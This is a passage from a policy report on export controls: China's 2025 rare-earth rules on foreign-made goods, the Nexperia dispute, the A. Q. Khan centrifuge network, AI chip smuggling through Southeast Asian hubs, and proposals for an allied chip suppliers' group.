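On 9 October 2025, ten days after the United States issued its rule on firms at least half owned by listed companies, China announced a much wider set of controls. It added five more rare earths to its control list, along with processing equipment, technical know-how, and some battery and graphite materials. The most ambitious part, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (MOFCOM, 2025), extended Chinese licensing to goods made abroad.

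Suppose a German company uses $2 worth of Chinese dysprosium in a $100 magnet and sells the magnet to a French motor manufacturer. The dysprosium is 2 per cent of the magnet's value, so the German company would need a permit from Beijing to ship it to France. The French company then puts the magnet in a $1,500 motor. The notice also covered parts and modules containing such magnets, so the motor would need a permit too, because the dysprosium is 0.13 per cent of its value. A $5,000 motor would not need one, because the dysprosium would be only 0.04 per cent of its value.

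The notice listed magnets, sputtering targets and certain rare-earth metals, alloys and oxides, but not chips. However, the ministry attached a form instructing sellers to warn customers that a finished product could also fall under the rule if covered Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1 per cent of its value. It is unclear how far along the supply chain the ministry meant the rule to apply.

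The legal basis for the notice is Article 49 of China's 2024 regulations on dual-use goods, as the law firm Jones Day explains in *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025). The article lets the ministry require licences from foreigners for three kinds of goods: Chinese goods, foreign goods that contain them, and foreign goods made with Chinese technology. The United States has a rule for each kind. The table compares the notice with *Part 734*, in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines the reach of its regulations.

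| | United States | China's Notice 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic goods resold abroad | Covered wherever they are | Listed items covered wherever they are |
| Foreign goods with domestic content | Above 25% for most countries, above 10% for a few, any amount for some chipmaking tools and other goods | From 0.1%, for listed magnets, targets and parts |
| Foreign goods made with domestic technology | Several versions, some covering any good | Listed items made with rare-earth mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling technology |
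| Foreign goods made with equipment based on domestic technology | Covered by most versions | No such clause |
| Destinations | Certain countries or organisations | Everywhere outside mainland China |
| Affiliates of listed buyers | Owned 50% or more by listed firms, counted together (suspended) | Owned 50% or more by a listed parent |
| Compliance statement for the next buyer | Optional | Required |

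China's 0.1 per cent threshold was far lower than the usual American ones. It meant that $1 of controlled content could bring a product worth up to $1,000 under control, compared with less than $4 under a 25 per cent threshold. For some chipmaking machines, however, the American threshold is lower still. A single $20 American chip can bring a $10 million machine under US control, whereas the machine would have to contain $10,000 of rare earths to reach China's threshold.

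The Chinese notice covered more destinations but fewer products than the US rules. A US rule aimed at China does not normally affect a sale from Germany to France, but the Chinese notice would have required a licence for it. The notice had no equivalent of the American rules that can cover any good sold to Huawei, and no clause for goods that foreigners make on Chinese-designed equipment. The American rules reach most of the world's advanced chips through a similar clause for American-designed equipment.

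The clause on technology is ambiguous in English. CSET's translation implies that a product must contain Chinese rare earths and also be made with one of the listed technologies, whoever owns the technology. Jones Day reads the clause as covering products made with Chinese technology, whatever they contain. Jones Day's reading fits Article 49 better because that article treats foreign goods containing Chinese materials as a separate category.

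Officials would in principle refuse licences for foreign military users and for buyers on China's control lists. They would decide case by case on exports for research on AI with potential military uses, and for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, memory chips with at least 256 layers, and the tools and materials for both. ASML and TSMC could therefore have needed Beijing's approval for some of their parts and materials, just as they need Washington's for some of their sales.

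The ministry defended export controls on rare-earth items as "an internationally common practice", according to the metals news service SMM. Ordinary export licences are common internationally, but the precedents for the rules on foreign goods were mostly American.

China suspended the clauses on foreign-made goods before they were due to take effect on 1 December 2025, so nobody knows how well companies would have complied. A European magnet company that depends on Chinese dysprosium would have had a strong reason to comply, since China could cut off its supply. A company that uses only Australian or recycled metal would have had much less reason.

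### The truce and its extensions

Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025 and agreed to suspend their latest measures. China suspended six announcements, including Notice 61, for a year from 7 November (Jones Day, 2025). In return, the United States suspended its rule on affiliates. It also dropped a threatened 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and kept other tariffs on hold, according to the White House's account (Fortune, 2025). On 9 November, China separately suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November 2026.

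After the truce, FDD's *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025) argued that Beijing had kept its strongest controls. FDD is a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, but its argument has merit because the April licensing requirements, which had actually caused shortages, stayed in force.

When the suspensions were about to run out in November 2026, China extended both of them by two months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, covers the October rules, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) covers the ban on sales to the United States. In early December 2026 the position was as follows:

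| Chinese control | Announced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | July 2023 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use goods for American military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Wider rare-earth and battery controls, including foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

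The October rules and the American rule on affiliates are now suspended until the same day, so each government can wait to see what the other does before extending its own suspension. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on remote access to chips took effect. They were friendly but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

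As with the American rule on affiliates, companies would be unwise to ignore Notice 61 while it is suspended. A manufacturer that plans its magnet purchases a year ahead has to find out now how much Chinese material its suppliers use.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese technology group Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips for airbags, lighting and other car systems. *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026) describes how three governments took action affecting Nexperia within a few weeks.

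The United States had put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, but this did not affect Nexperia, which was a separate company. The September 2025 rule on affiliates extended the restrictions to Nexperia because Wingtech owned more than half of it. By the end of that month, the Dutch government had used Cold War emergency powers to take control of Nexperia's Dutch operations. In early October, the Dutch authorities suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and transferred Wingtech's votes to an independent administrator.

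China then blocked Nexperia and its subcontractors from exporting chips from China. The company was vulnerable because more than 70 per cent of its chips are assembled, tested or packaged there. Carmakers could not quickly switch to other chips, because few had passed the same reliability tests. By late October Volvo and Volkswagen were warning that factories might close, and Honda had stopped production at a plant in Mexico.

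China eased the block on 1 November, just after the truce. By January 2026 the Dutch government had given up control as a gesture of goodwill, and European carmakers had worked around the shortage.

The Dutch government denied acting because of American pressure. But according to court documents, Dutch officials had told Nexperia that it might win an exemption from the US list if it removed Zhang. The American rule therefore probably influenced the decision, although the Dutch may also have had their own worries about how he ran the company.

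Tan blames the crisis largely on the American habit of acting alone. The argument is persuasive about who was harmed, since the United States suspended its rule after six weeks in exchange for concessions on minerals, while European carmakers went on looking for chips for another two months. It is less persuasive about the cause, because the Netherlands chose to seize Nexperia and China chose to punish the company's customers. Dutch officials also knew that the American rule was coming. More consultation might have led them to prepare for Chinese retaliation, but Nexperia's packaging would still have been in China.

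### Retaliation or an older habit?

The timing suggests retaliation. China's 2024 ban came a day after an American package of export controls, and its October 2025 rules came ten days after the American rule on affiliates. Jones Day notes that China's export controls had never before included a 50 per cent ownership clause and calls the clause an apparent direct response to the American one.

However, ten days is very little time to write a licensing system with product lists, end-use rules and compliance forms. Chinese officials may have added the ownership clause late, but they had probably prepared most of the rest much earlier. Article 49, which made the system possible, dates from 2024.

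China had also used rare earths as leverage before the United States restricted AI chips. In September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard ships near disputed islands, and Japan detained its captain. Japanese importers soon reported that rare-earth shipments from China had stopped, and the disruption lasted about two months. Beijing denied that it had ordered an embargo, and researchers still disagree about how much trade stopped. China had already cut its export quotas for all buyers that summer, which makes the effect of the dispute harder to isolate.

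American chip rules also don't explain some more recent Chinese restrictions very well. In February 2026 China put Japanese organisations on its export control lists, saying it wanted to curb Japan's "remilitarization". Kumar and Kotasthane list Chinese restrictions on sales of fertilisers, rare earths and tunnel-boring machines to India. Some of the October 2025 rules also had an ordinary commercial purpose. An analyst quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements* said the controls on rare-earth technology were meant to stop China's know-how from leaking to competitors.

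American practice seems to have had more influence on the form of the controls. In 2010 China was accused of withholding its own goods, but it did not claim authority over magnets that Japanese companies had already made. After the United States, the European Union and Japan won a World Trade Organization case against its rare-earth quotas in 2014, China needed another legal basis for restricting exports. Licensing requirements based on national security are harder to challenge, and the United States had shown how to extend them to goods made in foreign factories.

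China would therefore probably have used its minerals as leverage in a serious dispute even if the United States had never restricted chips. But it might not have claimed control over foreign-made goods so soon, and Washington would have found it easier to object. The European Community complained in 1982 that goods have no nationality. That argument applies equally to a German magnet containing Chinese dysprosium, but the United States can hardly make it while enforcing the foreign direct product rule.

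## Transshipment hubs and uneven enforcement

How well any export control works, whether it comes from Washington, Beijing or a supplier group, depends on where goods go after their first delivery. Many pass through trading hubs whose economies rely on re-exporting goods. Singapore's trade, for example, is worth three times its annual economic output, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025).

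Controlled goods get past both kinds of control at these hubs. A supplier group binds only its member governments. A member can ban re-export in its licence, but only the hub's own officials can inspect containers there, and they follow the hub's law. An American rule binds companies that need American supplies, such as large chipmakers, but a small trading firm set up for a few orders may not need them. The original seller may have acted in good faith, because its papers show a lawful buyer in a friendly country.

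The hub also has less reason to inspect shipments closely. Extra inspections slow its trade, and most of the harm they prevent would fall elsewhere. It resembles the country in the earlier three-supplier example that earns something on every sale and has little to fear from the buyer.

### Centrifuge parts from a Malaysian workshop

A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment programme, also sold centrifuge technology to other countries. Laufer writes in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005) that the full extent of his dealings is unknown. The order for Libya is the best documented, largely because of a statement by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004).

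Khan's middleman was B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had met Khan while selling air conditioners to his laboratory. Tahir told the police that he had shipped two containers of used centrifuges from Dubai to Iran in about 1994 or 1995, and that the Iranians had paid about $3 million in cash for them. Libya approached Khan in 1997.

In 2001 Tahir brought an order for machined parts to Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian workshop with about 30 permanent staff. The workshop bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore and shipped the finished parts to Dubai in four batches between December 2002 and August 2003. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the time. Police concluded that the staff thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

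On 4 October 2003 a search of the German-owned ship BBC China at Taranto, in Italy, turned up five containers that Tahir had sent from Dubai to Libya. They held more than 25,000 aluminium parts, including 2,208 casings. Tahir said that a Turkish supplier's equipment on the same ship still went on to Libya, and that another consignment arrived through Dubai two weeks later. In December Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programme.

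President Bush named one of Tahir's Dubai companies, SMB Computers, as a front for the network. The United States had more influence over Dubai than any supplier group did. But the Wisconsin Project's *Nukes 'R' Us* argues that the United States had done little to press the emirates about illicit trade because it relied on them for regional stability and to host American troops.

### Which acts were illegal

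Whether the people involved had broken the law depended largely on the country they were in.

| Place | Role in the network | Illegal there at the time? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Scomi made and exported the parts | No, according to the police | Malaysia held Tahir without trial until 2008 |
| Dubai | Traders received the parts and sent them on | Probably not, since the United Arab Emirates had no general export control law | No publicly known trial |
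| Switzerland | Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco helped supply Libya | Yes | Sentences of up to 50 months in 2012, with no further time in prison |
| Germany | Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, acted as a middleman | Yes | Five and a half years in 2008, including time already spent in custody |
| South Africa | Two engineers arranged work on piping for the plant | Yes | Suspended sentences in 2007 and 2008 |
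| Pakistan | Khan supplied centrifuges and designs | Unclear | A pardon, then house arrest until 2009 |

Malaysian police found that the country's nuclear licensing law did not cover the parts. Malaysian nuclear experts who saw photographs of them could not say for certain that they belonged to a centrifuge. Malaysia had no export law under which to charge Tahir. It arrested him in 2004 under the Internal Security Act, which Dawn notes allowed detention without trial.

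The police finding on the law is more convincing than their finding that Scomi's managers knew nothing. The prime minister's son owned the company, which made a neutral inquiry difficult. The police also put most of the blame on Urs Tinner, the Swiss consultant whom Tahir had placed in the workshop. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) names a Malaysian affiliated with Scomi, Shamsul Bahrin Rukiban, as another person in charge of buying the aluminium. His role doesn't prove that the managers knew what the aluminium was for.

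The Malaysian police had a fair complaint about Europe, because most of the middlemen they named were Europeans from Nuclear Suppliers Group countries that had the laws Malaysia lacked. Those countries could prosecute, but the results were modest. The Swiss case suffered because the Tinners had helped American intelligence and the Swiss government had destroyed many of the files. In January 2009, the United States imposed sanctions on 13 people and three companies linked to the network.

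### Resolution 1540

On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds every member state, including those outside the supplier groups. It requires states to:

- prohibit private groups and individuals from acquiring or supplying nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and the means to deliver them;
- control the export, transit, transshipment and re-export of related goods, and check who will use them;
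- set penalties for breaking these rules.

Under such a law, Malaysia could have controlled Scomi's exports and Dubai could have stopped the onward shipment. But the resolution has no common list of goods and leaves each state to judge what is "appropriate" and "effective". A Council committee reviews states' reports on their laws, but there is no automatic penalty for a state that does nothing. Some governments also objected that 15 Council members were legislating for the whole world.

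The main hubs passed export control laws at different times. Singapore already had its Strategic Goods (Control) Act of 2002, and its control list follows those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Wassenaar Arrangement and two other groups, although Singapore belongs to none of them. The United Arab Emirates passed a law in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010. Malaysia's parliament acted days before the prime minister went to a nuclear security summit in Washington, so American pressure probably mattered as well as the UN obligation.

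The United Arab Emirates passed an export control law in 2007, but companies continued to buy goods there for restricted organisations abroad. Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions* reports that from 2014 the US Commerce Department went after private companies that were buying for restricted Pakistani organisations, notably through the emirates.

### How many AI chips reach China

The resolution covers weapons of mass destruction, so it does not oblige any country to control AI chips in general. The trade in restricted chips is also far larger than Khan's was. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed study, estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

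To reach this figure, Epoch AI first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total because some allegations may be false or some chips may never have reached China, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000.

The total depends most on the second step, which is to estimate the share of smuggling that investigators have found. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really arrived, the total is 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent, 520,000 at 25 per cent and about 160,000 at 80 per cent. Epoch AI considers any rate in that range plausible and bases its central guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

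The other method starts from sales inside China, where selling the chips is not illegal and dealers advertise them. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of dealers by a range for the chips each one sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who import chips directly. The median estimate was 700,000 chips. The two results are close, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because both estimates have very wide ranges and include some of the same chips.

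Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged chips. The larger involves the server maker Supermicro, and the other involves the cloud company Megaspeed. The evidence in the Megaspeed case is a gap between two inventories, so the estimate based on allegations will fall substantially if the missing chips are found in a warehouse.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, earlier estimated chip smuggling in 2024 alone. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

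Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* provides a separate check by comparing Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling, and the category includes servers without restricted chips. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Even if the whole gap were smuggled chips, most of the chips in Epoch AI's total must have taken other routes.

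C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found 50 individual shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

| Estimate | Basis | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Press reports and online listings | 2024 | 140,000 chips (20,000 to 800,000) |
| ChinaTalk | The CNAS figure, projected forward | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
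| Epoch AI | Alleged cases and dealers in China | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Juniewicz | Mismatch in trade data | 2024–25 | $3.2 billion of servers through Malaysia |
| C4ADS | Shipments identified one by one | 2023–25 | $13.4 million of chips |

The C4ADS figure is so much lower because it includes only chips explicitly named in the records. It is a minimum, and the group says it almost certainly understates the trade.

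### Prosecutions in New York and Singapore

The largest criminal case began in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people associated with Supermicro. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) identifies one as a senior vice president and board member, and says the company is not a defendant. Prosecutors allege that the three steered about $2.5 billion of servers to an intermediary company, and that most of the servers it ordered for them went on to China. The indictment gives a specific value for the servers that reached China only for April and May 2025, when $510 million worth allegedly arrived. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the trial is due in 2027.

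Singapore has prosecuted too, but mainly for fraud. In February 2025 it charged three men with deceiving suppliers about where servers would end up, in a case reportedly linked to Nvidia chips (WorldECR, 2025). By July 2026 prosecutors had brought further charges against four people and charged four companies (Hsiao, 2026, *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*). In November they charged another executive over the purchase of 917 servers (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*).

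Singapore-based Megaspeed has not faced charges. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the sites it checked. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that American and Singaporean officials jointly inspected the company in June 2025 and interviewed its then chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that month. Singapore's police later found too little evidence to charge Huang over suspected false declarations, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

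The United States added Megaspeed to the Entity List only in late November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. By then the company had become part of the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, responded that his government was investigating whether Megaspeed had broken Singapore's laws.

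In describing their cooperation, Washington stresses the joint inspection, while Singapore says it "received limited information or assistance" from the Americans in its 2025 investigation. Both accounts can be right, since officials can visit a site together without sharing their evidence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a system for circulating refusals, though only among its members, whereas American chip controls have no standing equivalent for hubs.

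### Malaysia's permit rule

In March 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country (Fortune, 2025). That July Malaysia began requiring a permit to send American AI chips abroad. It relied on the catch-all clause for unlisted goods in the 2010 law it passed after the Khan affair.

Customs officers have since seized at least two shipments at Kuala Lumpur airport. In June 2026 they found 72 servers worth S$16.7 million that had been declared as computer components (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October they stopped another 30 servers, which were also falsely declared, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Officials have not named the chips' maker or the final buyer in the October case (Popular AI, *Malaysia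 seized $12 million in AI servers*, 2026), so it isn't certain that the servers were bound for China.

If each server held eight AI chips, a common number, the two seizures stopped about 800 chips. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips. The permit rule may deter some shipments, which seizure figures would not show, but it does not stop all of them. *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer said on 30 November that the server had originally gone to Malaysia.

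The permit also applies only when chips leave Malaysia. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that the country requires no licence to import AI chips and doesn't make data centres disclose their users. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia itself bars its cloud partners from doing more than 49 per cent of their business with Chinese customers.

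Washington has dealt with this through its own rules. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that sellers need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the company operates. JBizNews' *U.S. Closes Loophole That Allowed Advanced AI Chips to Reach Chinese Firms* (2026) says this closed a gap that opened when the government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. The regulations had covered companies headquartered in China since November 2023, so "loophole" may be too strong, and the guidance seems mainly to have removed doubt about whether they still did. It concerns future sales, so a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia can apparently keep the chips it already has. The November rule on remote access later dealt with rented computing power.

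### Tracking chips after the sale

The proposed Chip Security Act would let officials check whether someone has diverted exported advanced chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee passed a version in March 2026. The committee's text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on these chips. Faisal reports that the bill is one of the three chip bills lawmakers want to attach to the annual defence bill.

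The department could choose among several mechanisms, including periodic inspections, statements from companies and signals from the chip. For the signals, a trusted server would send the chip a message and time the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out every part of China. The test would not show who is using the chip.

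In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but it told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that it could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing.

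Nvidia has since taken a similar step. On 30 November it announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. At a Senate hearing three days later, Jensen Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The software should make it harder for a cloud company to lose thousands of chips unnoticed, but it will help less with a front company posing as one.

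*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill's "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, as nuclear inspections can be. An operator who knows the date can prepare. The criticism is sensible, though the bill's wording would still allow the department to order surprise visits.

### Do hubs enforce other countries' rules?

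Singapore's government enforces controls that come from the UN or the four supplier groups, but says it has no legal duty to enforce the unilateral rules of some 200 countries. Ministers added, however, that Singapore would not let companies use its good name to evade such rules through deception. Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025), issued in April, set out this position for traders and referred specifically to AI chips.

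The fraud cases follow from that position. Singapore can punish a buyer who lies to a server company, whether or not it supports the American rule that made the company ask. This gives the American rule some effect in Singapore, even though Singapore hasn't adopted it. Ministers can also say the same thing in Beijing as in Washington, which matters to a small trading state.

Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates accepted Resolution 1540 and the supplier groups' lists, although none of them was on the Security Council when it adopted the resolution and none helped write the lists. Having a say in the rules therefore explains little about why they accepted them. They did so partly because the UN has authority over all states. In 2004 the Malaysian police likewise endorsed a "multi-lateral approach" through the IAEA and rejected one in which a few countries monopolised investigations.

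But Malaysia responded faster to the American request than to the UN obligation. It introduced the permit rule about four months after the request became public, but took six years to pass the law that Resolution 1540 called for. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the American request, because Malaysia could act quickly in 2025 only by using the 2010 law. Malaysia also had more to lose, since data centres need American chips and made up almost 44 per cent of its approved investment in the first half of 2026.

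Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that unilateral controls leave gaps between jurisdictions, where circumvention tends to happen. The Khan case shows that supplier groups leave such gaps too. Resolution 1540 reduced them by requiring every country to legislate. No agreement yet imposes a similar duty for chips.

Supplier groups and governments that impose unilateral controls both depend on local officers for nearly all physical checks in the hubs, because they have few staff of their own there. In 2025 the US Commerce Department had about a dozen export control officers abroad, including one for Southeast Asia. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no staff, and the UN committee that oversees Resolution 1540 has at most nine experts, who study national laws and do not inspect cargo. Malaysia's customs service employs more than 10,000 people, although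 most of their work concerns taxes and ordinary smuggling.

Banks unofficially help the United States enforce its controls, because a US investigation deters lenders in a way that a breach of Resolution 1540 never has. Malaysian bankers told Teoh in November 2026 that about half the financing deals for new data centres had stalled while they waited for Washington to clarify its rules. One said that once the United States starts investigating a company, "no lender will touch you".

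## Proposals for a chip suppliers' group

Several American writers and lawmakers want the countries that supply AI chips and chipmaking tools to form a group. Their proposals range from a formal successor to COCOM to looser coalitions. Some governments already adopt the same controls separately, and the United States waives its own licence requirements for them.

### COCOM's daughter

Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, and Emily Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, made the best-known proposal in their article "COCOM's daughter?" in May 2022. Allied governments had long said that their laws let them control little beyond the supplier groups' lists. Wolf and Weinstein (2022) argued that the sanctions on Russia had disproved this, because the allies had changed their laws within months. They wanted to take the opportunity to found a new group of "techno-democracies"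 in Europe and the Pacific. It would exclude Russia, which belongs to three of the four existing groups.

The group would cover what the older groups could not. It would control goods that Russia was keeping off their lists and address China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies, China's military use of civilian technology, insecure supply chains, and surveillance equipment that governments use to abuse human rights. Members would control goods, uses and named buyers. As a first step, they could restrict exports of unlisted goods to military users in countries under arms embargoes, since many members already had some rule of this kind.

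Members would trade more easily with each other, and most US extraterritorial controls would not apply to their exports. In return, each would need a law allowing it to restrict sales to specific countries, and more staff to enforce it. Wolf and Weinstein left the exact membership open and did not propose a voting rule. They listed the lessons of COCOM among the questions for further study.

Wolf and Weinstein's optimism about allied laws was premature. Most of the gaps in those laws remained when CSIS surveyed them in early 2025. The two had warned, however, that legislatures were slow and that agreeing on China would be far harder than agreeing on Russia.

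### Smaller coalitions

Christopher Ford was Assistant Secretary of State for non-proliferation in the first Trump administration. In *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*, Ford (2022) recommended adding small "sub-regimes" of like-minded suppliers to the existing groups. His example for chips was a coalition of the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Britain.

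Members would control exports mainly by destination, with very tight rules for rivals such as China, loose ones for friends, and adjustable ones for everyone in between. They might occasionally have to penalise a friend that helped an adversary. Ford was relying on members to share a strategic outlook, and did not describe a secretariat or a way of voting. He had little patience with consensus in large groups, and quoted the philosopher George Santayana, who wrote that a universal veto makes impotence "not only constitutional but expressly intended and prized".

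Some evidence suggests that a loose coalition is not enough. In 2018 the State Department brought 15 governments together to build a "coalition of caution" over sales of sensitive technology to China. But Wolf and Weinstein judged that hopes for new joint controls had remained "largely aspirational" before 2022, and that the United States had acted alone.

Reinsch's CSIS commentary favours a similar design, a series of "mini-regimes" that each cover one technology and include only the countries that make it. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* proposes such a group for chipmaking tools, a "CoCom 2.0" made up of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. Its members would control the tools first and the rest of the chip supply chain later. The article criticises Wassenaar's consensus rule but does not propose an alternative.

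Membership would be voluntary, but Washington would use rewards and threats to get countries to cooperate. The model for the rewards is a US trade agreement with Taiwan, which offers better access to the American market. According to Just Security, Article 5.2 of the agreement obliges Taiwan to write the foreign direct product rule into its own regulations. The threat would come from the MATCH Act.

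### The STRIDE Act

In November 2025, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced U.S. Congress' *Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement Act* (2025), or STRIDE Act, which Just Security sees as the start of a chip suppliers' group. The bill would direct the Secretary of State to coordinate controls with every country that has significant chip technology. The controls would cover tools and their parts, design software, servicing, and materials such as the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography. Governments would also share information and work together against transshipment and backfill.

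The bill as introduced would not create a council in which allies could vote. The Secretary of State would judge whether each country's measures were "sufficient to fully prevent" the transfer of chip technology to countries of concern. If a country's measures fell short, an American review board would have 21 days to agree on a plan. The Secretary would recommend how to apply the foreign direct product rule to that country's products and which of its companies to put on the Entity List.

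The United States does not meet the "fully prevent" standard itself, given how many of Nvidia's chips smugglers have taken to China. The original STRIDE Act text contains many coercive measures, although Just Security calls the act the "carrots" and the MATCH Act the "sticks". The clearest reward it offers is a place in a network of trusted suppliers.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April 2026, according to AIP's *Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement (STRIDE) Act of 2025*. The vote on an amended version was 44 to 0, according to LegiList's *STRIDE Act*. Eight members of the same committee opposed the MATCH Act, but it has since gone further. Faisal lists it, but not the STRIDE Act, among the three chip bills cleared to join the defence bill. Congress may therefore set a deadline for allies before it requires American diplomats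 to build a suppliers' group.

### Matching controls without a group

Some suppliers already coordinate without a charter. In September 2024 the United States began to require licences worldwide for quantum computers and their parts, some advanced chipmaking tools, technology for a new type of transistor, and equipment for printing metal parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) reported "broad technical agreement" on the controls among partner countries, several of which had already announced or adopted their own.

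The American rule included a waiver called License Exception Implemented Export Controls. Once a country has an equivalent control on an item, American exporters can generally send that item there without applying for a licence. The bureau lists online which countries qualify for which items. A country can thus match the quantum controls without matching those on chipmaking tools.

The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* (2024) called the result a "new plurilateral control regime", one with more than two participants but fewer than the large groups. Such a regime can grow quickly. The bureau announced the rule on 5 September and added Denmark and Finland to the table on 17 September, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC)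 Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). The earlier talks must have taken much longer, but each government could act without waiting for the slowest.

Governments that control the same items can still make different licensing decisions. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that under the American rule, officials may presume approval, presume refusal or judge case by case, depending on the item and destination. Another government could list the same machine and still approve a sale to China that the United States would refuse. Quantum computing was probably an easy place to start, because suppliers had far less trade with China to lose there than in chipmaking tools.

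| Design | Who joins | Who decides | What it controls | How it enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and Weinstein | Techno-democracies, not named | Left open | Goods, uses and buyers beyond the older groups' mandates | National laws and coordinated enforcement |
| Ford | Six suppliers, for chips | Left open | Exports to rival countries | Better or worse trading terms |
| Just Security | Six suppliers | Left open | Chipmaking tools first | Trade deals and the MATCH Act |
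| STRIDE Act, as introduced | Countries with significant chip technology | The United States judges the others | Most of the chip supply chain | Foreign direct product rule and Entity List |
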